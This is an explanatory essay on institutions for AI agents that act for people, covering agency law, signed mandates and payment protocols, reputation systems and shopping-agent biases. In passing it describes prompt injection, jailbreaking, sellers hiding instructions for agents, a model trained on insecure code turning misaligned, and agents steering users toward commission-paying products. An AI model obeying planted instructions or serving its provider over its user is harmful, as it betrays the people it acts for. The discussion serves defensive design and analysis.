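# Designing institutions for societies in which AI agents act on people's behalf

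## What changes when software acts for people

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying something or filing a request, with little step-by-step direction. For example, an agent can go beyond answering a question about electricity prices, as a chatbot would, and sign the contract. Britain's four digital regulators use a similar definition. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026), they use the term for systems that plan and carry out actions on behalf of users, whereas ordinary generative AI only responds to queries.

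Contract law, liability, markets and elections developed among people long before software could act for them, and they rely at many points on facts that are true of people but not of programs.

A household that pays $2,400 a year for electricity tells an agent to find a cheaper contract. The household is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company that offers the agent is the *provider*. It may also be the *developer*, the company that trained the underlying model, but often it isn't. The agent compares tariffs on a comparison site (a *platform*), picks a supplier (the *counterparty*, whoever the agent deals with) and enters the household's details. All of them act within *institutions*, which are lasting sets of rules, with some means of enforcement, that shape how people deal with one another. The law that makes the contract binding is one example,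 and a rule that gives customers two weeks to cancel would be another.

### What it costs to deal and to delegate

The standard explanation for why a household that could save money has not already switched comes from Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase wanted to know why, if prices coordinate the economy so well, there are firms, in which a worker changes department because a manager orders it. His answer was that using prices is itself costly, because somebody has to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Economists now call the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them *transaction costs*.

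Suppose the best contract on the market would save a household $150 a year. Comparing tariffs, reading terms and filling in forms takes six hours, which the household values at $30 an hour. Switching would therefore cost it $180 in time, so it reasonably keeps its current contract. If an agent does the work and needs only ten minutes of instruction, the cost falls to $5 and switching is worthwhile. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to move markets somewhat closer to the frictionless textbook ideal by reducing such costs.

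Handing the job over creates a cost of its own, however. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied relationships in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide against the principal's. This is the *principal-agent problem*, and Jensen and Meckling broke its cost into parts:

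agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. This includes setting budget limits and operating rules as well as watching the agent, so a spending cap on a software agent counts. Bonding is what the agent's side spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad conduct. The residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best.

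Suppose the agent puts the household on a contract that saves $110 instead of $150, because the supplier pays the provider a commission. The household spends 20 minutes, worth $10, checking the result, and the provider spends $3 per customer on a refund guarantee. With the $40 in lost savings, agency costs come to $53. The household still ends up $95 ahead ($110, less $5 for instructing the agent and $10 for checking), so delegating was the right choice. It will probably never notice the missing $40, because finding the better contract would require the six-hour search it used the agent to avoid.

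Better instructions can partly close the gap. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and they have long considered such contracts impossible in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that the goals people give to AI systems have gaps for largely the same reasons. The table sets some of their parallels beside the household's instruction to "find a cheaper contract".

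| Why contracts have gaps | Why AI goals have gaps | In the energy case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects | Nobody mentions the heat pump that runs at 4 p.m., when the new tariff is dearest |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money | A full list of wishes would take longer to write than switching by hand |
| Courts cannot verify some facts | Known training methods cannot capture some goals | "A supplier that treats its customers decently" |
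| The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the goal | The household corrects the agent after the first winter bill |

Giving an agent a precise target for the easily measured part of its task can make the overall outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a result from the economics of incentives, that teachers paid by test scores teach to the test and neglect what it misses. An agent that pursues the lowest price per unit may likewise neglect reliability and service.

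Human contracts have gaps too, yet people still hire one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible doesn't fully solve the problem, because the boxes might hold urgent medical equipment, in which case nobody would care about the vase.

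That argument dates from 2018, when the typical example was a system trained on an explicit numerical reward. Modern language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and one would very likely steer around the vase. This weakens the part of the argument about knowledge, but the part about sanctions still holds, since the worker's contract also relies on her having something to lose.

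### How AI agents differ from human ones

A human energy broker would raise all of the same problems. Some of them change character when the broker is software.

A provider can run copies of one model for a million customers, who then share its mistakes. If 100,000 households each have an agent with a 5% chance of choosing a bad contract, and the errors are independent, about 5,000 households will get a bad contract, and the total will rarely fall outside the range from 4,800 to 5,200. If the agents are instead copies with a single flaw, which a new kind of tariff has a 5% chance of triggering, the average is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance that no household gets a bad contract and a 5% chance that all 100,000 do. An insurer that had set its premiums for independent errors would go bankrupt if the shared flaw were triggered. Hadfield and Koh note that independent, unbiased mistakes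 cancel out in a large market, while shared ones can pull prices away from what people want. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

Agents also exchange information almost instantly, whereas people explain things slowly and incompletely, and agents have no inborn dislike of dull work. Hadfield and Koh infer that designers could remove the temptation to shirk, and with it the need for monitoring. This seems too hopeful, and it is hard to reconcile with their point that nobody can be sure what goal a trained model is pursuing.

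That doubt arises because people cannot tell what these systems aim for by inspecting them. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers adjusted in training, none of which specifies an objective. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Developers keep their data and training procedures secret, so outsiders see even less. People cannot inspect a human broker's mind either, but they have long practice at guessing what a broker on commission wants.

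A broker who cheats can lose savings and a reputation. An AI agent owns nothing that a court could seize, and no equivalent of a birth register ties it to anyone. Hadfield and Koh note that states once worked hard to make people identifiable. The Qin dynasty, for example, imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. Somebody else has to answer for an AI agent unless lawmakers give it legal personhood, which would let it own assets, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

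Finally, Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that end users will seldom program the agents that act for them. Providers, model developers and advertisers, which they call "shadow principals", can all shape what the agent favours. Search engines and social networks raised the same worry, but with agents the influence extends to the purchase itself, and the user may still believe that nobody else influences the agent. The better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it and the more damage it can do if it acts against the user's interests. The law has long addressed this problem in human intermediaries through a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in the principal's interest and free of undisclosed conflicts of interest.

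### Whether the old models still apply, and how soon it matters

Hadfield and Koh argue against taking existing economic models of human buyers and sellers and simply relabeling the humans as AI. In several experiments language models have made choices consistent with textbook rationality. But Hadfield and Koh write that there is little evidence on whether the models have stable preferences and beliefs, and that the top model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing on a test of strategic economic reasoning. They also caution that the technology changes so fast that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next, and the GPT-4 Turbo score is already out of date.

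Their stronger reason is that small differences between people and AI agents can grow large once many agents respond to one another. They also describe a model by the economist Annie Liang that shows how far a relabelled theory can go wrong even without such feedback. In it, AI stand-ins can search with almost no effort for a match among an infinite population of other people's stand-ins, but each represents its person slightly wrongly. When enough traits matter, these errors add up, and people would do better to meet just two candidates in person. A theory that treated the stand-in as a human who can search more easily would have predicted the opposite.

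Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on the chapter, accepts that the potential is immense but disputes the timing. He ranks the obstacles by difficulty. The first two are technical, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they are solved. Users must be able to explain the task, and the agent must actually try to do it. It is harder for the agent to succeed once others react to it, and harder still to get the information it needs from people and other systems. The hardest step is getting permission to act from partners, customers and regulators. For example, an agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could grasp, which raises the questions of who would sign it and whether the signatory should be liable for a text that no human can read.

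Bryan draws a comparison with a farmer in 1885, who could easily foresee an electric lamp in the kitchen and a motor car on the road to market. But the large gains came from the tractor and the electric pump, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Thirty years later, the farmer would still have been waiting for many of these. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to trail their abilities in the same way, "perhaps by many years". He is arguing from analogy and gives no figure for the delay, but the argument does yield a usable prediction that agents that fit into existing arrangements should spread quickly, and those that need new arrangements slowly.

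### Personal agents in late 2026

The agents now available mostly fit into existing arrangements. On 17 November 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google was making Tasks, the mode in which its Gemini assistant acts for the user, free in six countries. Tasks had launched in May as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers only (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). The release is reaching hundreds of millions of people in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026).

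Woodward's examples come from his own household. When asked to book a car service, Gemini phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold and put an appointment in his calendar, all in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Businesses can opt out of such calls, which is a small example of Bryan's last obstacle. After a surprise electricity bill of $389, Gemini went through old statements and traced the cost to a heat pump that switched on around 4 p.m., at peak prices. It also shops and pays, and users can set a hard spending cap beforehand. The vendor chose these successes, so they show that Gemini can do such things but not how often it fails.

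Meta, like Google, has an AI agent that acts for people. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that the agent, Muse, also sends emails and plans trips. Shared technical standards connect such products to the outside world. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* lists the Model Context Protocol, which links models to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers work together.

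Estimates of how many people use AI agents differ more than eightfold. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, in which 68% said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least weekly. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reported a survey of 7,675 people by Channel V Media that put use at 8%.

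A third poll, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), helps to choose between them. It found in May that 65% of American adults had used any large language model in the past week. Unless nearly every chatbot user also runs an agent, many of SEON's respondents must have been counting chatbots as agents. The 8% figure looks more accurate for software that acts, although it predates Google's free release and may already be too low. The surveys agree more closely about money. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested, and in the Channel V Media survey 40% would let an agent act for them while only 18% called agents a good idea.

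### The decisions to be made

In October 2026 the same four British regulators stated that existing law applies to AI agents, and in November they published an open letter urging firms to approach them early. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomes both steps but complains that no senior figure in government has yet set out how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf. Applying existing law also leaves much unsettled, because that law assumes an intermediary who has a name and assets they fear losing. The remaining choices build on one another. For example, a court can hardly decide who pays when an agent exceeds its authority if nobody recorded what that authority was.

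1. What authority does the agent hold? The household needs a mandate, a recorded statement of what the agent may do, within which limits and for how long. The supplier needs a way to check it, such as a digitally signed credential.
2. Whose interest does the agent serve when its provider earns a commission?
3. Which suppliers, platforms and public services must admit it?
4. Who pays if it signs a ruinous contract?
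5. What rules should govern markets in which the suppliers use agents too?
6. Should agents bargain for people over shared problems, such as when the heat pumps on one street may run? A deal there can create externalities, costs or benefits for people who are not party to it.
7. May an agent speak or vote for its principal as a citizen, for instance in a consultation on a new power line?
8. Who supervises agents, and how can authorities test a rule before they adopt it?
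9. How do people keep control once suppliers, courts and public agencies have come to depend on agents?

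## Giving an agent authority and letting others check it

Before a household's agent can sign an energy contract, the household has to grant it a mandate, and the supplier has to check that mandate. Somebody also has to record how the agent uses the mandate, and the household must be able to withdraw it. How much care these steps need depends on the law, which sometimes holds people to contracts they never wanted.

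### When an agent's contract binds its user

Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. A human agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown him. He has *apparent authority* to do what the counterparty reasonably believes he may do, as long as that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. These definitions follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law.

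Suppose the household writes to a supplier that a broker handles its energy, and privately tells the broker to sign nothing longer than two years. The broker signs for five. He had no actual authority to do so, but the supplier knew of no limit, and brokers ordinarily settle the length of a contract. The contract therefore probably binds the household, which has to pursue the broker for its loss. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule keeps the costs of trade low because counterparties need not investigate every claim of authority before they deal. But if the broker had shown the supplier a letter stating the two-year limit, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that he might sign for five, and the household would not have been bound. A mandate that counterparties can read protects the person an agent acts for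 in the same way.

Software fits this scheme badly. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only persons can be agents. On a strict reading, this is worse for the user than hiring a broker, who can exceed his authority. Since a tool has no authority to exceed, whatever it does counts as the user's own act. Courts may instead apply the agency rules by analogy, though South and colleagues think it is uncertain how those rules will adapt. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, raises the same question about an agent that malfunctions or has been *jailbroken* (tricked into ignoring its restrictions).

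Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 American states have adopted, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The household therefore cannot escape a contract merely because nobody read it. Ordinary contract law governs the terms, and section 14 has no rule for a program that departs from its instructions.

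The Act can release a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. It has no matching rule for a person whose own agent makes the same mistake. Another provision could help more. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues argue that checking an agent's credential would be the digital equivalent of such a procedure. If they are right, a supplier that agreed to check mandates and then didn't could lose its five-year contract.

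The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) went further, though it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the counterparty may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A supplier probably could not rely on a contract at ten times the market price, or on one it obtained by hiding instructions to agents on its website. Unless the supplier had received a mandate limited to two years, the five-year contract would probably stand, because nothing about it would make a supplier suspicious.

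What a counterparty "knows" is less clear when it also uses software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had made trades at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. The judges looked at what the programmer of the software that profited had known and believed, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. That test suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, but it helps much less with a language model, whose developer cannot foresee individual trades.

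### Writing the mandate

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "renew the energy contract", from limits on resources, meaning the accounts, files and websites that an agent can reach. They would build a mandate mainly on resource limits and have ordinary software enforce them. A rule that gives read-only access to last year's bills has one meaning, and it holds even if somebody deceives the model. Instructions in plain English are easier to write, but a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different places. Such instructions are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Formal rules, however, grow long, differ between computer systems, and describe open-ended tasks poorly.

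Under the proposed compromise, the user writes the limits in plain language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves the result. For the household, "find something cheaper but don't tie us down" might become a list: licensed suppliers only, at most 24 months, an exit fee of no more than $50, access to meter readings but not to the bank account. The household has to decide what "tied down" means, which is probably the main benefit of the translation. The rules still don't cover contingencies that both the household and the model missed, such as the heat pump. South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle translation errors and that old limits go out of date as circumstances change. They leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work.

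A mandate also has to settle when the agent must stop and ask. Suppose a British user's agent makes a mistake in 2% of purchases, a mistake costs 40% of the price on average, and an interruption costs the user £2 in time and annoyance. Asking is worthwhile if the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the interruption:

0.02 × 0.40 × price > £2

price > £250

The expected loss on a £100 purchase is 80p, so the agent should buy without asking. On a £1,000 purchase it is £8, so the agent should ask first.

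The £250 threshold assumes that the user catches every mistake. A user who catches only half gets half the benefit from each question, so the threshold doubles to £500. For a user who catches a tenth, it is £2,500. Attention also depends on how often the agent asks. South and colleagues describe "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without a proper review, but have no measurements of it for AI agents. If it is severe, an agent that follows the £250 rule for a busy user could ask so often that the user stops reviewing requests properly. The user might then catch more mistakes with a higher threshold.

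The 2% error rate is also an average. If the agent gets 0.5% of repeat grocery orders wrong, it should ask about those above £1,000, but if it gets 10% of first purchases from unknown shops wrong, it should ask about those above £50. It should ask before some actions regardless of how much money is involved, such as sending medical records, which could go to the wrong person. The agent also needs a limit on total spending, because an attacker who has taken it over and knows the threshold could otherwise make twenty purchases of £249, or £4,980 in total, without triggering a question.

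Asking for approval can also shift blame from the provider to the user. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a record of the user's explicit approval makes it easier to assess who is responsible for a harmful action. Providers therefore have a reason to ask for approval more often than is good for their users.

### Proving the mandate to a counterparty

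The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the user's password, but the service then can't tell the agent from the user. The usual alternative is OAuth 2.0, the standard an airline might use to let a calendar app read a customer's bookings. OAuth suits agents poorly, as the survey *AI Identity* (2026) explains, because it assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes in a single step, from one app to one service. Agents often act long after the user has left, and one task may take them through several services. Without changes to the standard, an agent ends up reusing the user's own access token or holding a broad, permanent key, and the records no longer reliably show who did what.

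South and colleagues extend OAuth and its companion for signing in, OpenID Connect. Their scheme relies on *digital signatures*, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. For the household it would work like this:

1. The household signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed statement of who the user is.
2. The household registers its agent there. The agent receives its own token, with a unique identifier and, if wanted, a description of its abilities and weaknesses.
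3. The household signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens and contains the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address at which anybody can check whether the household has revoked it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a supplier.
5. The supplier verifies the signatures, the expiry time and the limits before it lets the agent sign.

The proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives a sample token for an email assistant. The token is valid for 24 hours and names the user who delegated the task. It permits the assistant to read email, draft replies and view the calendar, but not to send anything. A mail service that checks the token could block an outgoing message even if someone had tricked the model into writing it.

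A token can also record what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment, which it cannot process. The only sign of this in the agent's recommendation is a standard caveat that it did not use all the information, and the doctor overlooks it. If a token had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

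The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the identity provider handles every sign-in, so it can track which services the agent visits. Users could instead hold *verifiable credentials* themselves and reveal only the part that a counterparty needs. These protect privacy better, but fewer tested tools exist for renewing and revoking them on a large scale. Second, the household's agent may hire another agent, and *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that lets a counterparty verify the whole chain of delegation. South and colleagues suggest that the hired agent restate its limits in formal terms for approval, for instance as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. That produces a useful record, but somebody other than the hired agent still has to enforce the limits.

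### A signed payment, step by step

Standards for payments are further along. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for sign-in standards, took up Google's protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for a common standard. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Google's protocol standardises how consent is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent complements it by standardising how that consent is verified as evidence.

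AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has one mode for users who approve the final basket themselves and another for users who are away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains sample mandates for the second mode, using the example of a user who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers for at most $200.

1. The agent writes down its task in two *open* mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items and merchants, and the payment mandate contains the maximum amount.
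2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows both to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The software signs them with the user's key. Each mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price, here $199.
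4. The agent signs *closed* mandates for this basket alone. They contain a *hash* of the merchant's statement, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the statement.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and issues a token for this purchase. The merchant checks the basket against the checkout mandate and takes the payment.
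6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In a simpler variant, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf. This removes the need for a separate credential, but each merchant has to decide which providers to trust.

The protocol's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker, including the user's own agent. Checks by ordinary code limit the damage. A deceived agent may buy the wrong one of two permitted items or pay $199 for something that costs $150 elsewhere, but it cannot exceed the user's limit and spend $2,000. Users can also set a total budget for repeated purchases, which stops an attacker from buying twenty things at £249 each. These limits only work if developers implement them correctly, and the documentation is inconsistent. It defines the maximum amount in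 whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who copied the wrong convention could set a limit that is off by a factor of a hundred.

An agent could also use a single mandate to pay for two baskets at different shops, neither of which can see the other's order. The specification forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. If an agent ignores this rule, the payment side could still stop the second payment, because it can see both transactions. But the specification only permits wallets and networks to reject overlapping mandates and does not require them to.

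Together, the mandates and receipts record what the user approved and what the merchant sold, but not the conversation in which the user explained the task. If the user asked for shoes under $100, but the agent wrote a limit of $200 in the mandate and the user approved it without reading it, the evidence will favour the merchant. The specification does not cover how disputes are resolved or who bears the loss when an agent acts beyond its mandate. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the technical body for card-payment specifications, had released a draft framework for comment. The framework would let participants in a card payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, information they do not routinely exchange today.

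### Taking authority back

Telling an agent to stop ends its actual authority. Its apparent authority can last as long as a counterparty reasonably believes that nothing has changed, so the household also has to tell the suppliers. The delegation token of South and colleagues contains an address where suppliers can check for a revocation before signing. A supplier that could have checked but didn't will find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

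Short expiry times are simpler because they need no lookup. If a user changes her mind at a random moment during the life of a 24-hour token, the agent can still use it for another 12 hours on average. The sample sneaker mandate lasts one hour, which cuts the average to 30 minutes. But an hour is too short for an agent waiting for a price to fall. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, but its documentation also describes mandates as long-lived and advises providers to give users a way to manage active ones. Managing them should not depend on the agent alone, since an attacker who controls the agent may also control the list of mandates it shows. Cancelling through the wallet or bank is safer because either can refuse to release the money.

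### Knowing who is behind an agent

A valid mandate shows that some user authorised a purchase, but not whether that user keeps promises or could be found if they broke one. Chan and colleagues divide the missing information into three parts. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its keeper. *Certification* provides assurance about some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. An *agent ID* is a unique identifier that the other information can be attached to. Each running copy of an agent has its own ID, because copies of the same software can serve different users and behave differently.

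Existing identifiers are inadequate because many users can share an internet address and an OAuth token works for only one service. The token therefore cannot connect an agent's activity across several counterparties or link helper agents to the agent that created them. Registration would provide a common list in which a counterparty could look up an ID, as in the AI AGENT Act's registry. The list need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release one only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

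IDs help only if the parties an agent deals with recognise and demand them. A shop that deals only with agents can refuse those without an ID, but one that also serves people and ordinary programs cannot easily do so, because an agent without an ID can pose as a person.

Certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often did not carry out the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is probably because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from the seal. A certificate for AI agents would face the same problem unless someone audited the certifiers. Chan and colleagues add that meaningful guarantees may be impossible for some properties, such as whether an agent will ever violate a safety rule.

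### Reputation and the price of a new identity

When the same two parties trade repeatedly, the victim of a cheat can stop dealing with him. Strangers in a large market rarely meet twice, so others have to punish the cheat. According to *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), people may stay honest even if they know nothing about each other, because they fear that a cheated trader will start cheating others and the dishonesty will spread back to them. But then a single accident can destroy honest trade throughout the market. Honest trade is much more robust if each participant carries a label, such as "in good standing", that is updated truthfully after every deal and visible to the next partner. If participants are patient enough, such labels can sustain honest trade even though nobody sees a full history.

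An example shows how this depends on identity. An honest trader earns 10 a period. A cheat takes 40 once, and everybody then refuses to deal with him. The discount factor is 0.9, so 10 next period is worth 9 today. Honest trade forever is therefore worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, or 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, which is more than the 40 from cheating.

Now let the cheat buy a new identity next period for a price *F* and trade honestly from then on. Honesty pays only if

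100 ≥ 40 + 0.9 × (100 − *F*)

which gives *F* ≥ 33.3. Cheating again and again, with a new identity each time, leads to the same threshold.

| What happens after cheating | Value of cheating once | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 40 | 100 |
| New identity, free | 130 | 100 |
| New identity for 20 | 112 | 100 |
| New identity for 33.3 | 100 | 100 |

The simplest remedy is to charge everybody 33.3 on entry. An honest regular still gains 66.7, but someone who expects only 30 from a lifetime of occasional trade will stay away. A market can instead make newcomers wait. Four periods without trade reduce the value of a fresh identity from 100 to 65.6, a loss of 34.4, which is just enough to replace the fee. Honest newcomers bear this loss too.

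*Proof of personhood* avoids charging honest newcomers. Adler and colleagues, in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), proposed a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person only one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, so services cannot combine their data, but someone banned from a service cannot return to it under a new name. South and colleagues propose combining such credentials with delegation, so that a service could admit an agent on proof that it acts for a real person.

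A new identity then costs as much as somebody else's credential. If people rent theirs out for 20, cheating becomes profitable again. Companies need a separate solution because one fraudster can own several. Chan and colleagues describe an individual who recently defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music artificially and creating many fake accounts to stream it. Limiting each person to one account would have made that much harder.

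Copying makes things worse because it gets around the example's limit of one cheated counterparty per identity per period. If three copies of an agent present the same good record to three counterparties at once, before anyone can update it, they take 120. That is more than the 100 that honest trade is worth if the copies bring in no extra honest business. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, shows by simulation that copying does not determine who owns a copy or who owes its duties. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software completed the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The technical steps were identical, but depending on the rules the copy was an independent supplier, capacity licensed by its original owner, or a successor that shared its source's duties. Gurney leaves open whether a copy should inherit a reputation. The arithmetic suggests attaching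 records to the principal or provider instead of the copy, and limiting how many deals one record can support at a time.

### Erased records and expired ones

Labels like Kandori's work only if participants cannot tamper with them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies a market of strangers who can erase entries from their own records. A cheat who deletes the evidence looks like someone with less experience, so others cannot punish him without also punishing newcomers. Pei proved that sufficiently long-lived participants in such a market will almost always cheat if cheating is the better choice in any single encounter.

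This conflicts with the privacy tools described above. Selective disclosure lets a user reveal only the relevant part of a credential, so a user with a bad record can hide it. That works for a mandate, because a merchant needs to see only the limits that apply to its own sale, but a reputation record must be kept by someone other than the person it describes. Records can also be falsified. Signed receipts prevent a trader from inventing sales to real customers, but not from trading with accomplices or with his own fake accounts. Proof of personhood helps prevent fake accounts but does little to stop accomplices.

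A record can expire even if its subject cannot erase it. In the example, permanent exclusion is harsher than necessary. If the cheater cannot get a new identity, four periods of exclusion are enough, because cheating then yields 40 plus the discounted value of returning, a total of 99, which is just below the 100 from staying honest. Exclusion has to last longer if cheating often goes unnoticed, for example 11 periods if the chance of detection is 50%.

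Mistakes strengthen the case for expiry. Suppose the system wrongly records one honest deal in 50 as a cheat. Under permanent exclusion, the value of honest trade falls from 100 to about 85, because nearly every honest trader is eventually excluded by mistake. If exclusion lasts five periods, honest trade is worth about 93 and cheating about 89, so the shorter penalty still deters cheating and roughly halves the loss to honest traders. There is another reason to let entries about AI agents lapse, which is that an update can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Old entries are then poor evidence of how the agent will behave, though they remain better evidence about the person or company that runs it.

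Reputation and registration also carry risks that the calculations leave out. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked activity logs to identify agents worth targeting and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit. Losing anonymity can also expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. The identification required should therefore depend on what the counterparty stands to lose. A shop that has been paid in advance for a pair of shoes needs to know very little about the buyer. An energy supplier that bills after a month of delivery needs to be able to find the customer, and a forum that allows only one account per person needs proof of personhood but not a name.

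## Making agents serve the people they act for

An agent can stay within its mandate and still choose badly for the person it represents, either because it misreads what she wants or because it serves the company that provides it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) illustrates the first problem with a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website without saying which selling methods she would accept. The second problem can arise even when the request is clear. For example, a user may ask for the best headphones under £100, and the agent may recommend the pair that earns its provider a commission.

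A user can rarely tell whether an agent has misread her or steered her to serve its provider's interests, but the two problems need different remedies. A more capable model will misread its user less often, but it will also be better at steering her if its provider has a conflict of interest.

### Errors that sellers can exploit

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what agents buy for a user who has expressed no particular wishes. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings and badges so they could tell which feature had changed an agent's choice. The three models they tested, all from 2025, preferred cheaper and better-rated products, much as people do, and they also preferred products in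 the top row.

The researchers estimated how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224, and price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller who moves up a row can therefore multiply the price by *k* without losing sales, where

1.623 × ln *k* = 1.224, so *k* ≈ 2.1

Placing a product in the top row can offset a doubling of its price in an AI agent's choice, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offsets an increase of only 17%. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

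Sellers can exploit an agent's habits, such as favoring products in the top row, without bribing it. A shop that sells places in that row is also selling influence over the agent's choice. Sellers can also reword their product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, its share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, once by 23.6 percentage points. Newer models made fewer mistakes on simple tests, such as picking the cheapest of otherwise identical items, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But updates can also change a bias instead of removing it, as when one update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

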